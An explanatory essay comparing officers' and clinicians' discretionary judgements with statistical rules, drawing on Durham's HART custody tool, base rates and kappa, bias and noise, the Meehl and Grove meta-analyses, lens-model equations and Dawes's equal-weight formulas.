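# Expert judgement versus statistical models in classification: the evidence on officer discretion and its reliability

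## What officers classify and how their judgements are measured

When police in England and Wales arrest someone, a custody officer decides whether to bail, detain or prosecute them, or to use a scheme that keeps the case out of court. The decision rests partly on what the officer thinks the suspect is likely to do later. Officials in other fields sort people in a similar way. Probation officers set levels of supervision, bail judges choose whom to release, employment caseworkers pick out the jobseekers who need most help, and child protection screeners decide which reports deserve a visit. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared expert judgements with simple statistical formulas. They ask which is more accurate, how far experts agree with one another, whether experience improves their judgements, and what their time costs.

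In autumn 2016, Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, had its custody officers record forecasts about suspects. According to Urwin (2016), *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, officers answered whether they expected each suspect to be arrested again in the Durham area within two years, and whether they expected any of the new offences to be serious, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence. A suspect was low risk if the officer expected no new arrest, moderate risk if the officer expected an arrest but no serious offence, and high risk if the officer expected both. A computer model, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), graded the same suspects on the same scale, and the force hid its grade from the officer. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police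 predictive AI* reports that police used HART on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021, though Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020 because of the work needed to keep it current and properly supervised.

An officer here is any official or professional with authority to place a person or case in a category. Discretion is the officer's freedom to choose the category, with or without a recommendation from a formula. A statistical rule is a fixed formula, points score or decision tree that always gives the same category for the same recorded facts. Some rules are short enough to fit on an index card, such as the score described in the National Institute of Justice's *The Pitfalls of Prediction* (2013), which ranked applicants to the Los Angeles police by how likely they were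 to end up joining. An applicant with some problems in the background questionnaire (13 points), a high school diploma (4) and a home in Los Angeles County (5) scored 22 points and had a predicted 20% chance of joining. HART is a much larger statistical rule that runs 34 facts about the suspect through 509 decision trees. Each tree produces a grade, and the suspect receives the most common one.

Agencies seldom treat the result of a rule as final. US federal probation officers score each person under supervision on 15 items, for a total between 0 and 18, and the total places the person in one of four risk bands. The officer may then override this result by choosing a different band (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020, *Risk Assessment Overrides*). Policy overrides apply to whole classes of case specified by the agency, such as people with convictions for sex offences or signs of severe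 mental illness. Discretionary overrides are for cases where the officer thinks the score misjudges a particular person, and the officer must justify the change in full. A supervisor must approve both kinds. Only discretionary overrides provide much evidence of how well officers judge individuals.

The usual argument for discretion is that officers have private information, meaning facts available to them but not to the rule. In Durham they clearly did. HART used only the force's own records, while custody officers had local knowledge and access to national databases (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). Urwin checked nine suspects' files by hand and found that five contained national warning markers, such as those for violence or mental health, that the model had not received. She could not tell whether those markers would have improved the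 forecast.

### Three kinds of task

The standard for a correct classification depends on its purpose. A custody officer who grades a suspect high risk is predicting an event, and someone can check the record two years later to see whether it happened. But the recorded outcome is an arrest for a serious offence, which is not quite the same as committing one. Three of Urwin's nine files concerned suspects whom HART had graded low risk and who were then counted as serious offenders. Police took no further action over the new arrest in two of these cases, and a court found the suspect not guilty in the third. Officers' own decisions can also hide the outcome, since nobody learns what a defendant would have done on bail if the judge refused it (the selective labels problem).

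Other categories have no later event to check against. Whether a report about a child meets an agency's definition of neglect depends on a standard that experts wrote and experts apply, so the right answer is usually what a well-qualified panel would say. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one way to produce such answers, used there to check automated graders of AI output. Senior experts write the standards, and a largely separate pool of experts applies them. A senior expert settles each disputed item, or a larger group does when reasonable experts disagree deeply. Either method gives a usable answer but does not show that the losing side misread the case. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates two meanings of a correct label. If the standard is the raters' consensus, a lone dissenter is wrong by definition, but if it is each rater's own validated interpretation,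 two officers can differ and both be right.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that every reference set results from choices that could have been made differently. One of their cases is a classifier of Martian terrain that was 74% accurate with fourteen classes of ground and 92% accurate after researchers merged them into five. Neither figure is the true accuracy, and which one matters depends on whether the people landing a rover need the finer distinctions.

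When officers allocate a service, the right choice is the person it would help most. The benefit to a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is their outcome with the service and Y(0) is their outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so an officer's individual choice cannot be marked right or wrong. Researchers can only estimate the average benefit for people of a given type, ideally from a trial that assigns the service at random.

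Officers and agencies often use people's risk to judge how much they would benefit from help, which can be misleading. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed trials in which New York community colleges sent randomly chosen students reminders to renew their financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. If a college could remind only half its students, choosing those least likely to file on their own would have done very poorly. The best policy put students with middling chances of filing first and those with the lowest chances last, and would have kept about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone.

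Reminders are a light intervention, so the same pattern may not hold for housing or drug treatment. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by risk tends to beat choosing them at random, and that the difficulty of estimating benefit can explain why risk remains popular. With better estimates, choosing by benefit did better unless policymakers cared very strongly about helping high-risk people regardless of how much those people gained. "Risk" is also ambiguous. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes the risk a person would face with no intervention from the risk that appears in past records. The recorded risk also reflects any help people received, so a group may appear low-risk because earlier officers looked after it well.

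Durham's grades were predictions, but a moderate grade also made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution and tried to deal with the causes of offending. A correct forecast that someone will commit a minor offence does not show that Checkpoint will help that person. The force needed a separate randomised trial to test whether the programme worked, and the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* describes one as under way.

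### Accuracy when a category is rare

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judgement matches the right answer. Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events of 2013, which its builders had not used in making it, and it gave the right grade out of three in 62.8% of them. To see what such a figure can hide, it helps to merge the moderate and low grades and ask only about high risk. Her percentages convert to these counts:

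| HART's forecast | Serious offence within two years | No serious offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 931 | 1,821 | 2,752 |
| Moderate or low | 834 | 11,296 | 12,130 |
| Total | 1,765 | 13,117 | 14,882 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that actually belong to the category, here 1,765 out of 14,882, or 11.9%. HART's accuracy on the simpler question is 82% (931 plus 11,296, over the total), which is higher than 62.8% only because the question is coarser, as with the terrain on Mars. An officer who never called anyone high risk would be right more often, 88% of the time, but would miss every serious offender. The rarer the category, the higher the accuracy of an officer who does this.

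The two kinds of mistake need separate counts. HART made 1,821 false positives, or cases wrongly put in the category, and these were about two thirds of all its high grades. It made 834 false negatives, or cases wrongly left out, and so picked out 53% of the serious offenders. The balance was partly deliberate. Durham regarded missing a dangerous suspect as the worse error, so the builders set the model to accept more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives.

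In the summary, Urwin puts the rate of the worst error at 2% and concludes that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding it. The 2% is the share of *low* grades that were followed by a serious offence (108 suspects). This is well below the base rate of 11.9%, so the low grade does distinguish lower-risk suspects. But the 98% figure doesn't account for another 726 suspects who were graded moderate and went on to commit serious offences.

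The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common summary measure that does not reward calling nobody high risk. It is the chance that a judgement ranked a randomly chosen person who went on to offend seriously above a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The officer who never says "high" ranks everyone equally, and so gets 0.5 despite being 88% accurate. HART's three grades have an AUC of about 0.75 for serious offending.

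AUC does not account for where an agency draws the line between grades or which errors are more serious. It also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If predictions are well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people given a 20% chance of an outcome will have that outcome. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment* criticises research on risk tools for relying on AUC and largely ignoring other aspects of performance.

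Because dangerous suspects are rare, it is hard for officers to learn to recognise them and hard to score officers' judgements. The Cambridge criminologist Lawrence Sherman, quoted in the University of Cambridge article, compares such suspects to needles in a haystack, too rare for any one officer to meet often enough to recognise them on sight.

### Agreement between officers

Often there is no outcome to check, or none yet, so researchers instead measure inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different officers reach the same result on the same case. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this too is misleading when some categories are rare.

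Suppose two officers each grade the same 100 cases. Both say "high" in 10 and both say "not high" in 70. They split the other 20 evenly, so that each is alone in saying "high" in 10 of them. Raw agreement is 80%. But each officer says "high" 20 times in 100, and two people doing that at random would both say "high" in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "not high" in 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone would give them 68%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

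kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each officer had used the two grades equally often and they had still agreed on 80 cases, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. The same raw agreement rate can therefore reflect quite different amounts of shared judgement.

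In 888 Durham cases from autumn 2016, custody officers and the HART model gave the same grade 56% of the time. But both graded more than half of all suspects "moderate", so chance alone would have produced 45% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.20.

Officers can agree closely and still be wrong. Agreement measures reliability, the consistency between judges, rather than validity, the match between a judgement and what it is meant to predict or measure. Two officers who never rate anyone high risk agree in every case, but their ratings have no validity as forecasts of serious crime. Officers who trained together may also all read too much into the same cue, or all overlook the same one. This problem matters most in prediction and allocation, where a whole office could agree on which students most needed a reminder and be wrong about whom it would help. Agreement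 counts for more with categories that experts define, because expert consensus is often the only standard available.

### Bias and noise

Officers who agree but are wrong share a bias, an error that runs in one direction on average. Noise is scatter in their judgements. Olivier Sibony, who wrote a book on noise with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defined it to McKinsey Quarterly as "unwanted variability in professional judgments". Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* gives the example of sentencing. If judges consistently punish a certain crime too harshly, they are biased. If one judge gives a month for it, another a year and another seven years, the system is noisy. A system can be both biased and noisy.

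Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare bias and noise to shots at a target. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, and a noisy team's shots scatter. From the back of the target, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, the scatter is still clear, but nobody can tell whether a tight cluster is on centre. Researchers can therefore measure officers' noise in an afternoon by giving one case file to twenty of them, without knowing the right answer. Measuring their bias requires the right answer, which for a two-year forecast is not available until the two years have passed.

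A statistical rule always gives the same result for the same facts, but it can be wrong in the same way for everyone. HART correctly classified 73% of serious offenders in its builders' estimate and 53% in the 2013 test. Some loss of accuracy is normal on new data, but Urwin also found signs that offending had changed since the years covered by the training data, a change the model would not reflect until someone updated it.

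Noise can also enter before the formula runs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that staff score most prison and probation tools by hand and have to interpret items such as whether a prisoner is a "social isolate", which leaves more room for interpretation than whether the prisoner has had any visits. In a Minnesota study summarised by the bureau, Duwe and Rocque compared hand scoring of a prison risk tool with automatic scoring. The staff were consistent by the usual standards, with intraclass correlations (an agreement measure for scores, on which 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.94, but the automatic version still predicted reoffending better. Where the correlation fell to between 0.60 and 0.74, a range conventionally rated "good", the AUC for hand scoring was 0.05 lower than for automatic scoring. Duwe and Rocque estimated that scoring of that quality would add more than 1,000 misclassifications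 a year among the roughly 8,000 people leaving Minnesota's prisons. That is a projection for staff less consistent than Minnesota's own, but it shows that inconsistency reduces accuracy even when every officer fills in the same form.

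## Reviews of studies comparing experts with formulas

In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study of 3,000 parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner he took 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also forecast who would succeed on parole. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count gave a forecast for everyone. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

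Similar studies followed in other fields. In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' forecasts of first-year grades with a formula that used only an aptitude test score and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, as well as personality and interest inventories, an eight-page personal record and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well. Wittman's 1941 scale predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across 343 patients and five grades of outcome, it was right about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the hospital's psychiatrists. The hospital's staff also judged the outcomes, but any bias from this probably favoured the psychiatrists.

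The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies comparing experts with formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted one as favoring the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to contain an error, and Grove and Meehl count it as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

Meehl separated collecting information from combining it into a forecast, and asked only about the second step. Test scores and interview impressions can both be combined by a formula or weighed up informally by a psychologist. Many of the 30 items in Wittman's scale were psychiatrists' own judgements, some as speculative as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. The scale beat the psychiatrists partly by using what they had observed. A custody officer's impression of a suspect could likewise be one item in a points score, so evidence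 in favour of formulas does not count against having officers interview people.

### The large reviews

In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published the largest of the early reviews, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. It was a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. They looked for every study published in English since the 1920s that predicted human behaviour or a health-related matter and reported the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical forecast. They found 136, on subjects including diagnosis, parole violation, pilot training, business failure and football results. Grove and Meehl had already summarised the review in 1996.

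The reviewers left out studies in which the experts and the formula judged different people, and some in which experts could decline to judge hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists had done. They also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have everything the other had. In most of the studies, the experts had all of the formula's information and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts.

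For each study, the review took the median difference in accuracy between the two methods and counted a win only if the difference was large enough to matter, roughly that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Formulas won 64 studies (47%), experts won 8 (6%) and 64 were ties. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate. The eight studies that experts won had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and to the experts having extra information.

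Formulas seldom did worse than experts, but in slightly more than half of the studies they were not clearly better either. Grove and Meehl argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper, but that is an argument about cost, not accuracy. The tally also counts every study equally, regardless of its size or how carefully it was done.

Extra information rarely put the experts ahead of the formulas, though Grove and Meehl accept that it probably helped them to draw level in some of the 64 ties. Interviews seem to have hindered the experts. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Grove's team found experts fell further behind formulas when they worked from clinical interviews.

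*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies and found a modest overall advantage for statistical methods. In the most stringent sample, of 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. Only four usable studies dealt with offending, and the average advantage in these was 0.17 standard deviations, small by the usual conventions. The gap was narrower when clinicians knew the base rate. As Viljoen and colleagues note, Ægisdóttir's team called the evidence for formulas "not overwhelming". The team also urged both sides of the debate to be more temperate. Grove's team reported similar results, and sounds more confident mainly in the 1996 article with Meehl.

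### Diagnostic rules in medicine

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) reached a different conclusion. It covered 31 studies that compared doctors' judgement with a statistical rule on the same patients. Each study looked at one of 13 conditions, most often a blood clot in the lung or leg. The review included only rules that researchers had tested on patients from a different time, place or setting from those used to build the rule.

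They counted two things: how many patients each method cleared (classified as not having the disease), and what share of the cleared patients did have it. Their 41 comparisons between a rule and doctors who had not seen its result came out as follows:

| Share of cleared patients who had the disease | Rule cleared more patients | About the same | Rule cleared fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower for the rule | 0 | 0 | 2 |
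| About the same | 7 | 16 | 10 |
| Higher for the rule | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The rule did better on one measure without doing worse on the other in 7 comparisons, and the doctors did so in 14. The remaining 20 were ties or trade-offs. Sanders and colleagues concluded that rules are rarely superior to doctors, and that many of the differences probably come from different thresholds for calling a patient ill.

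One of the reviewed studies shows how much the cut-off matters. Kabrhel and colleagues (2005) compared emergency doctors with the Wells score, a points score for clots in the lung, on 607 patients. The doctors cleared 73% of patients, and 6.3% of those they cleared had a clot. When only scores below 2 counted as low risk, the Wells score cleared 54%, of whom 4.0% had a clot. When scores up to 4 counted, it cleared 74%, of whom 5.5% had a clot. In the review, the score with the lower cut-off counts as clearing fewer patients for a similar rate of missed clots, and with the higher one it counts as a tie. The two versions differ only in their cut-off and rank the patients in the same order.

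Some of the ties are also weak evidence that the two methods were equally good. In a tuberculosis study by El-Solh and colleagues, the rule identified all 11 patients who had the disease and the doctors identified 7. With so few cases, the difference in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, so the comparison was counted as a tie.

In 33 of the 46 comparisons in the review, the doctors also recorded their findings on a structured form, which may itself improve diagnosis. In some studies they knew that every patient would have the definitive test anyway, so they could say that no X-ray was needed without risk. This may be why doctors seemed more sparing with X-rays than the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs one, in two of the three studies of ankle and foot injuries. In a French randomised trial where doctors' decisions determined who was X-rayed, they X-rayed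 99.6% of patients when they used their own judgement and 79% when they applied the rules. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the review's 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

### How far the reviews conflict

Ties were common in the reviews. Among the remaining comparisons, formulas won 64 to 8 in Grove's review, while doctors won 14 to 7 in the medical review. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Many of Grove's studies reported hit rates, which penalise an expert who accepts more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous people, a trade-off also built into HART. Some of the formulas' 64 wins could therefore reflect different thresholds rather than better judgement. Sanders and colleagues reported the two kinds of error separately, but could not name a winner when one method made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

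The tasks also differ, because a doctor looking for a broken ankle is examining something that is already there, while a probation officer is forecasting what someone will do over several years, much of which depends on events that nobody can foresee. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since Grove's review included medical studies and the experts' eight wins were not concentrated among doctors. The medical review is good evidence that a published rule may fail to beat a competent professional with a checklist, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of crime, which it did not cover.

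### Objections to the comparisons

In Grove's review, neither training nor experience made much difference to how experts compared with the formula, which weakens the argument from defenders of expert judgement that the studies used poor experts. The experts ranged from people with no relevant experience to highly trained medical specialists. A 1965 study by Goldberg also casts doubt on the suggestion that clinicians would outperform the formula if they were told about their mistakes. Judges of a personality test learned after each of 861 cases whether they had been right, and still did not come close to a formula that gave equal weight to four scores. An individual officer may be better than average, but Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who believes this of themselves should keep a record and check.

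A more serious objection is that researchers often tested formulas on the cases they had used to build them. A formula fitted to one set of cases reflects chance patterns as well as real ones, so it performs better on those cases than it will on new ones. This objection largely doesn't apply to the early comparisons. Burgess gave all his factors equal weight, Wittman took her weights from earlier research, and Sarbin used a cross-validated formula. But the study selection rules that Grove and Meehl describe did not require a test on new cases.

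Statistical models predicted violence much less accurately on new cases than on the cases used to build them. In a 1994 review by Mossman, which Viljoen and colleagues summarise, the models had an average AUC of 0.89 on the original cases and 0.71 on new ones. Clinicians averaged 0.67, so the models' lead shrank from 0.22 to 0.04, though it was still statistically significant.

### Forecasts of offending

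The general reviews contain little about crime. Viljoen and colleagues found that Grove's and Ægisdóttir's reviews each included ten or fewer studies of offending, although hundreds of papers on risk assessment cite them to support structured tools. Viljoen and colleagues examined nine reviews and 46 of the original studies of unaided judgement, and rated 89% of the 46 studies at high risk of bias.

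In 41% of the studies nobody had recorded a forecast, so the researchers inferred it from a legal decision, such as whether to release a prisoner. Such decisions may also depend on how blameworthy the person is or how full the jail is. In most studies the experts were also working on live cases, while researchers always filled in the structured tools. A clinician who thinks a patient is dangerous may take steps to prevent violence, and if those steps work, the forecast will count as wrong.

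In 1981 John Monahan reviewed the five studies then available and estimated, in an often-quoted finding, that clinicians' predictions of violence were right at most a third of the time. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* explains that the complaint behind such figures was about false positives. HART's high grades had a similar error rate, which is normal when the event is rare, so his estimate cannot show that clinicians are worse than a formula.

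Viljoen's team concluded in 2021 that risk assessment tools were probably more accurate than unaided judgement, but that the evidence was poorer than most people assumed. They then carried out the review they thought was missing, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which included only studies that compared the two directly. The 31 studies covered 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement did, even after the team allowed for risk of bias. This result held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome. Of all the reviews, this one provides the best evidence on the kind of forecast that police and probation officers make.

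### The broken leg

The reviews treat experts and formulas as alternatives, but an officer with discretion can follow the formula in most cases and override it in a few. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast should ignore the formula. Officers who override a score often believe they have seen something equally decisive.

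Grove and Meehl answer that if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, because the two are right equally often when they agree. The studies show that experts are not more accurate overall. Grove and Meehl add that a broken leg is unusual because anyone can verify it and its effect is almost certain. An officer's sense that a suspect has begun to reform cannot be verified, and it does not reliably predict what the suspect will do.

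Grove and Meehl also admit a gap in this argument. Experts disagree with a formula either because they know an unusual and important fact or because they have weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Disagreements of the first kind might usually be right but still be too few to make up for the second. In that case, forbidding officers to act on unusual and important facts would make their judgements worse. Grove and Meehl suggested teaching experts to overrule the formula only when the reason is very clear, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

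## Why a simple formula can beat an expert

Psychologists use an equation based on Egon Brunswik's lens model to separate an expert's extra knowledge from bad or inconsistent weighing of the facts. In this model, a person uses facts they can observe, such as a suspect's age and past arrests, to judge something they cannot, such as whether the suspect will offend. The Brunswik Society (2025) calls these facts cues and notes that they usually overlap to some degree.

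To use the equation, a researcher takes a set of cases and fits two formulas to them, each a weighted sum of the recorded facts. One formula predicts the outcome and the other predicts the expert's judgement. Then:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between judgements and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The four terms are also correlations:

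- Re, between the outcome and the formula for the outcome, measures how predictable the outcome is from the recorded facts.
- Rs, between the judgement and the formula for the judgement, measures how consistently the expert uses those facts.
- G, between the predictions of the two formulas, measures how well the expert's weights match the best ones.
- C, between the parts that the two formulas leave unexplained, measures what the expert adds. It is high if the expert is unusually worried about the same people who turn out worse than their records suggest.

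Suppose an expert has G = 0.9, Re = 0.6 and Rs = 0.7. The first half of the equation is then 0.378, and the second half is about 0.57 × C. If C is 0.1, the expert's accuracy is about 0.44. A formula that copies the expert's weights is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1 and the second half disappears. Its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.54, which is higher than the expert's.

If C is 0.4 instead, the expert's accuracy is about 0.61. This is higher than the copy's accuracy and slightly higher than that of the best-weighted formula, which is Re, or 0.60. The expert is more accurate than the copy when C is above about 0.28.

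A low Rs has two possible causes, and only C distinguishes them. The officer may be tired and grade similar suspects differently, or may be alert and respond to something outside the record.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these figures for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. On average, C was 0.05, the judges' accuracy was 0.55 and the accuracy of their copies was 0.64. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 when judges had to work out the facts for themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. Officers often have to work out the facts for themselves, so the overall average of 0.05 probably understates what they add.

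Even so, the copies were more accurate than the judges on average in every category of task that Karelaia and Hogarth examined. The data favour the copies because about four fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and because Karelaia and Hogarth usually took C to be 0 where a paper gave no value for it. They also calculated the copies' accuracy from G and Re instead of testing the copies on new cases. A second review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found lower accuracy among judges, averaging 0.42 over 43 tasks and 0.22 in psychology.

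### Copying the judge

The copy wins by removing noise. The standard formula for the damage that noise does is:

observed accuracy = accuracy without noise × √reliability

Reliability here is the correlation between an officer's two fresh judgements of the same cases. If the expert in the example departs from their usual weights only at random, C is 0 and reliability is Rs², or 0.49. Accuracy is then multiplied by 0.7, falling from 0.54 to 0.38. Averaging four fresh judgements of each case would raise reliability to about 0.79 and accuracy to 0.48. Errors in the outcome record, such as offences that never lead to arrest, also lower measured accuracy in this way, but they affect both officers and formulas.

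Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated the personality test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the test's 11 scores but not the patients' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When he fitted each formula to a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

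The gain was small, from an average accuracy of 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for their copies, while the best-weighted formula reached 0.46. Most of the gap between the psychologists and the best formula therefore came from poor weights, which a copy preserves. In Goldberg's figures, the copy beat every psychologist only on the 200 profiles from one setting, though Grove and Meehl report the result without that limit. They also cite a 1981 review by Camerer as reporting that 15 studies had replicated the basic result.

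Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, which was better than copying them one at a time. A copy of this average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. But averaging requires every psychologist to rate every patient, whereas a copy can rate patients without them.

One apparent exception is a 1976 study in which Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their copies about 72%. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some very lopsided financial ratios, 72% of the copies were more accurate than the officers they were based on. The result evidently depends on how the researcher prepares the data, so it is hard to count as evidence for either side.

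### Roughly chosen weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the copies succeeded because of the experts' weights or would have done so with almost any weights. He and Corrigan had generated 10,000 formulas for each of several tasks. They chose in advance whether each fact should count for or against the outcome, and drew the size of its weight at random. They also tried giving every fact equal weight. The figures below are correlations with the outcome, averaged over the judges, copies or random formulas where there were several:

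| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

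Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights or better, so the copies' accuracy depended little on the experts' sense of how much each fact mattered. Equal weights beat the judges in all four rows and beat fitted weights in three. The judges' figure in the last row is uncertain because it is based on only 23 students.

Equal weights work because formulas that weight the same facts differently still tend to rank people similarly. Suppose one formula gives past arrests twice the weight of age, and another does the reverse. If the two facts are on the same scale, the formulas' scores correlate at 0.80 when the facts are unrelated and at 0.93 when the facts correlate at 0.5. Adding up weak signals also improves prediction substantially. If four facts each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and at 0.2 with one another, their sum correlates with the outcome at 0.47.

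Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per fact before they beat equal weights on new cases. For a list of 21 facts, like the one Burgess used for parolees, that would be 315 to 420 cases. With plenty of data, fitted weights usually predict better than equal weights. Grove and Meehl report that weighted formulas did best in their review and that simple sums of raw scores did less well. Their comparison puts equal weighting at a greater disadvantage than Dawes's does, because he first put all the facts on a common scale. In a sum of raw scores, a fact measured in hundreds will outweigh one measured in units.

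The choice of facts can matter more than the weights. In Goldberg's task, equal weighting of all 11 scores gave 0.34, but a formula that added three of them, subtracted two and ignored the rest reached 0.44. Dawes thinks experts are most useful for choosing the facts, because people are much better at selecting and recording information than at combining it. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

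Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, a formula that simply subtracts how often a couple fight from how often they make love. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones. Harford adds that researchers should ask couples how happy they are before the counting starts, because one woman filed for divorce after seeing her totals.

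### When the formula has to win

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) argues that statistical rules beat experts almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge forecasts by their average performance. Suppose 100 suspects have identical records and 20 of them will offend. Someone who has only the records cannot tell the suspects apart, so they should give each one the same probability of offending.

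One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person offends and 0 if not, so a lower score is better. The best forecast for this group is its offending rate, 0.2, which scores 0.16. An officer who says 0.1 for half the suspects and 0.3 for the other half, but can't tell them apart, will score 0.17 on average.

Repeating this for every group of identical records gives the best possible set of forecasts, and each forecast depends only on the group's rate. A different way of scoring changes what the agency should do with the rate, but the rate is still all it needs to know about the person. For instance, if the agency thinks missing an offender is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should grade every group with a rate above 20% as high risk. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure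 determines which procedure is best.

The argument applies only when there are a few possible outcomes, such as arrest or no arrest. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, which would presumably include what to do for a neglected child. The facts must also be machine-readable, although a person may have to observe and record them first. Recht notes that this condition rules out fewer cases than it did in 1954, because language models can now process health records.

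The officer and the rule must also work from the same facts. If the officer in the example could really tell the two halves apart, so that 10% of one half and 30% of the other went on to offend, the officer's forecasts would score 0.15 and beat the rule.

Finally, everyone must accept averages as the test. Recht objects that the person affected by a decision cares about their own case, and that a judge or family doctor may consider benefits that the score leaves out. Grove and Meehl respond to the point about individual cases with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single bullet and the other with five. The prisoner should choose the first, even though they will play only once. The example counts against the claim that rates are irrelevant to individuals, but it does not address Recht's point about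 benefits that the score leaves out.

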